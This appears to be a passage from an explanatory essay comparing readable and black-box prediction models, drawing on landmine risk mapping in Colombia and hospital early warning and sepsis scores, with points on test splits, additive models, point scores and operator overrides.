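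Extra features clearly hurt performance when the models were tested farther from where they were trained. Dulce Rubio and colleagues trained neural networks on Antioquia and tested them on five municipalities in Bolívar, a distant department. With distance to past events as its only feature, the network had an average AUC of 0.900 and 322 false alarms. With all the features, it had 0.878 and 722. Retraining the full network with data from the other Bolívar municipalities made it worse, at 0.790 and 1,535. RELand had 0.937 and 247 without any Bolívar data. A complex model can learn patterns that still hold in a new region, but extra features can also lead it to learn patterns that hold only where it was trained.

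### What random test splits would have hidden

A less careful test would have pooled the cells from all the municipalities and held out a random sample. Suppose mined cells always come in adjacent pairs, and a researcher holds out 20 percent of the cells. A program that only marks the neighbours of known mined cells would find about 80 percent of the held-out mined cells, because the other cell in each pair has about an 80 percent chance of being in the training data. The same program would find none in a municipality with no known mined cells.

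Flexible models can benefit from this in less obvious ways. RELand's data include facts about whole municipalities, such as population, average altitude and income per person. A neural network can combine these to identify a municipality and learn how many mines it had. With random splits, that would look like predictive skill and would probably favour the neural network over logistic regression. The researchers would also have missed most of the variation between municipalities, which an organisation needs to know about before it enters a new one. Dulce Rubio and colleagues criticise earlier studies of landmine risk for a worse practice, reporting only how well their models fitted the training data.

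The right split between training and test data depends on how people will use the model. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two analysts with the same payment records. One looks for fraud among past transactions and can test on a random sample of them. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and has to test on later transactions. RestoreAI needs a test on a field that wasn't used to fit the regression, with lines that use only the finds made before each decision. Kischelewski and colleagues ran such a test, but on only one field.

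### Hospital alarms

Hospitals offer much larger comparisons than mine clearance does. Many use early warning scores, which alert staff when a patient on an ordinary ward may be about to get much worse. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six of these scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. In 16,693 of these stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care.

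The table shows five of the scores. NEWS and MEWS are sums of points that a nurse can work out on paper. The other three are commercial products, including eCART, which is a boosted-tree model. The alerts are counted at a moderate-risk threshold, which the researchers set to make the scores about equally sensitive.

| Score | AUC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
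| NEWS | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

eCART, the best complex model, clearly outperformed NEWS, the best simple one. At one threshold, eCART detected almost as many deteriorations as NEWS with 41,540 fewer alerts, so staff would have had about five alerts for each patient who got worse, instead of eight. NEWS gave earlier warning at this threshold, a median of 31 hours before deterioration compared with 22 for eCART. At a higher threshold, eCART detected 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS with slightly fewer alerts, and its warnings came earlier.

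Greater complexity did not guarantee better predictions, though. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that NEWS also outperformed the Epic Deterioration Index, whose structure and parameters Epic has not made public. A hospital that chose the commercial score because it assumed the score was better would have given up both accuracy and transparency.

The comparison isn't fully independent, because the paper's affiliations include AgileMD, the company that sells eCART. NEWS also uses only a few bedside measurements, while eCART adds laboratory results, so a readable model with eCART's inputs might have closed part of the gap. Still, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports a similar order in a larger set of records, with an AUC of 0.834 for eCART and 0.766 for NEWS. eCART came first in every hospital.

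### A logistic regression that nobody could read

In 2018, Epic, which supplies software for patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe this first version as a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It was the same type of model as RestoreAI's, but Epic kept the formula secret.

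Epic's sepsis model did poorly when tested outside the company. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent tests and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results varied between hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

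One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alarm based on the order adds little to what they already know. A doctor outside the company would probably have spotted this quickly from the list of features, but people can interpret a logistic regression only if they have access to it.

In 2022 Epic replaced the regression with boosted trees. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC in every system, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Boosted trees can't be credited with the whole gain, because Epic also addressed the earlier problems in the method and each health system tuned the new version to its own records.

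Even the better model produces many false alarms. With the threshold Wong and colleagues set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, staff would have to assess between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. That threshold also ranged from a score of 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

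### One curve for each feature

Between logistic regression and the black boxes there are models that bend but can still be read. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds = β₀ + *f*₁(γ) + *f*₂(δ)

As before, γ is a tile's progress along the line and δ is the tile's distance from that line. Logistic regression is the special case in which both curves are straight. An operator reads the height of one curve at the tile's γ and of the other at its δ, then adds the two numbers to the intercept. The flexible model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records was of this type.

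Curves can reconcile the demining experts' estimates, which RestoreAI's equation could not match. With an intercept of 3.30, a curve that falls to −1.10, −2.20 and −3.30 at 100, 200 and 500 metres along the line gives exactly the risks the experts stated. A second curve can do the same for distance from the line.

With the extra freedom, the experts' six estimates no longer fully determine the model. All six are for tiles on the line or level with the middle of the cluster. For a tile 200 metres along and 100 metres away, the model above gives 25 percent. An intercept of 2.75, with curves adjusted to match the same six estimates, would give 37 percent. Only data or further questions to the experts could settle which is right.

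The Explainable Boosting Machine, one of the models in TabArena, builds its curves from very small decision trees. It fits a tree to one feature, adds a small fraction of that tree's predictions to the model, moves on to the next feature, and repeats the cycle many times. The trees for each feature add up to a single curve made of small steps. If the effect of one feature depends on another, the program can add a term for the pair, which an operator reads from a coloured grid. Such a grid could represent mines that switch from one side of a road to the other between sectors, a pattern that no sum of separate curves can match.

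The curves in an additive model have most of the same problems as coefficients. If two features are strongly correlated, one curve can rise and the other fall with little change in the predictions, and a suppressor variable still gets a curve, as it would get a weight. With only about 100 mined tiles for training, a curve may have bumps that reflect just two or three mines. Forcing risk to fall steadily with distance from a road would remove the bumps, but it would also hide a real gap between the road and the first row of mines.

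### Points that a person can add up

A point score, by contrast, makes the model coarser. NEWS is one example, and the experts' equation for RestoreAI converts easily into another. If one point is worth 0.55 in log-odds, a tile starts with 5 points and loses one point for every 100 metres along the line and one for every 50 metres away from it.

| Points | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
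| Stated risk | 94% | 84% | 63% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

A tile 310 metres along and 90 metres away loses three points for the first distance and two for the second. That leaves a score of 0, which means a risk of 50 percent. The full equation gives 51 percent. A deminer could work out the score in the field without a calculator, but the risks are as overstated as the experts' original figures.

Rounding can create ties between quite different tiles. A tile 51 metres along and 26 metres away loses two points, and so does a tile 149 metres along and 74 metres away. The score gives both 84 percent, while the full equation gives 90 and 75 percent. A team that uses the score to choose its next tile would need a way to break the tie, such as measuring the distances exactly.

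Rounding the weights themselves can be worse. If a point is worth 1.0 in log-odds, three weights of 0.4 all round to zero, although together those three features can change the log-odds by 1.2. Searching directly for the whole-number weights that fit the data best is therefore safer than rounding a finished regression. That search is harder, but a computer has to do it only once.

### Deciding for a particular minefield

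None of these comparisons can show how much predictive power an organisation would lose by using a readable model where it works. To measure that, it has to test the candidate models on the same held-out regions and compare their results region by region. This pairing removes the variation that comes from some regions being harder than others. Even so, if the true gain were as large as RELand's over logistic regression, the organisation would need roughly 20 to 70 municipalities for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, depending on how strongly the two models' results are correlated. With three or four regions, the comparison will often be inconclusive.

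The comparison should count errors by their practical consequences. For a demining team, these are the mined tiles it would leave unsearched and the days it would spend on clean ground, at the threshold it would actually use. Results for hospital models also depend on what is counted. Wong and colleagues found that the new Epic sepsis model had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 when they counted each hospital stay once, but 0.75 to 0.86 when they counted every prediction and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours. The lower range is closer to what a nurse responding to individual alerts would experience.

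The organisation also has to include what operators do with the output. Suppose a model would leave *m* mined tiles unsearched. Operators rescue a share *c* of them through overrides, but their mistaken overrides leave another *b* mined tiles unsearched. The number that remains is

*m*(1 − *c*) + *b*

Suppose a readable model misses 12 mined tiles and a black box misses 9. If operators caught a tenth of the black box's misses and made equally many mistaken overrides with either model, they would have to catch about a third of the readable model's misses to end up with the same number of missed tiles.

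It is unclear whether they would do so, and the apartment experiments give no reason to assume it. Much of what helps a deminer override a model, such as a map of the finds and the searched ground, could be shown beside a black box too. Rudin points out one advantage that does depend on seeing into the model, which is that an operator with outside knowledge can check whether the model already includes it. If a villager says that soldiers camped by the river, and distance to the camp is already a feature, raising the risk again would count the same fact twice. A list of the features might be enough to prevent this, even without the weights.

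An organisation could measure *c* and *b* without putting anyone at risk by using fields that teams have already cleared. It could hide some of the finds, ask deminers to mark the tiles where they would depart from each model, and then check those departures against the hidden finds. Different deminers should see different models, because someone who has worked on a field with one model will remember the field when using the next.

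A complex model can be useful even if the team never sees its output. Rudin accepts black boxes as a way to find out how much accuracy is possible. If one does much better than the readable model on unseen regions, the places where they disagree may point to something the readable model lacks. RELand, for example, gives noticeable weight to whether people use the land for livestock, since animals would probably set off mines on active pasture. A logistic regression could include the same feature, but the organisation would then have to repeat the comparison on regions it did not use to find the feature.
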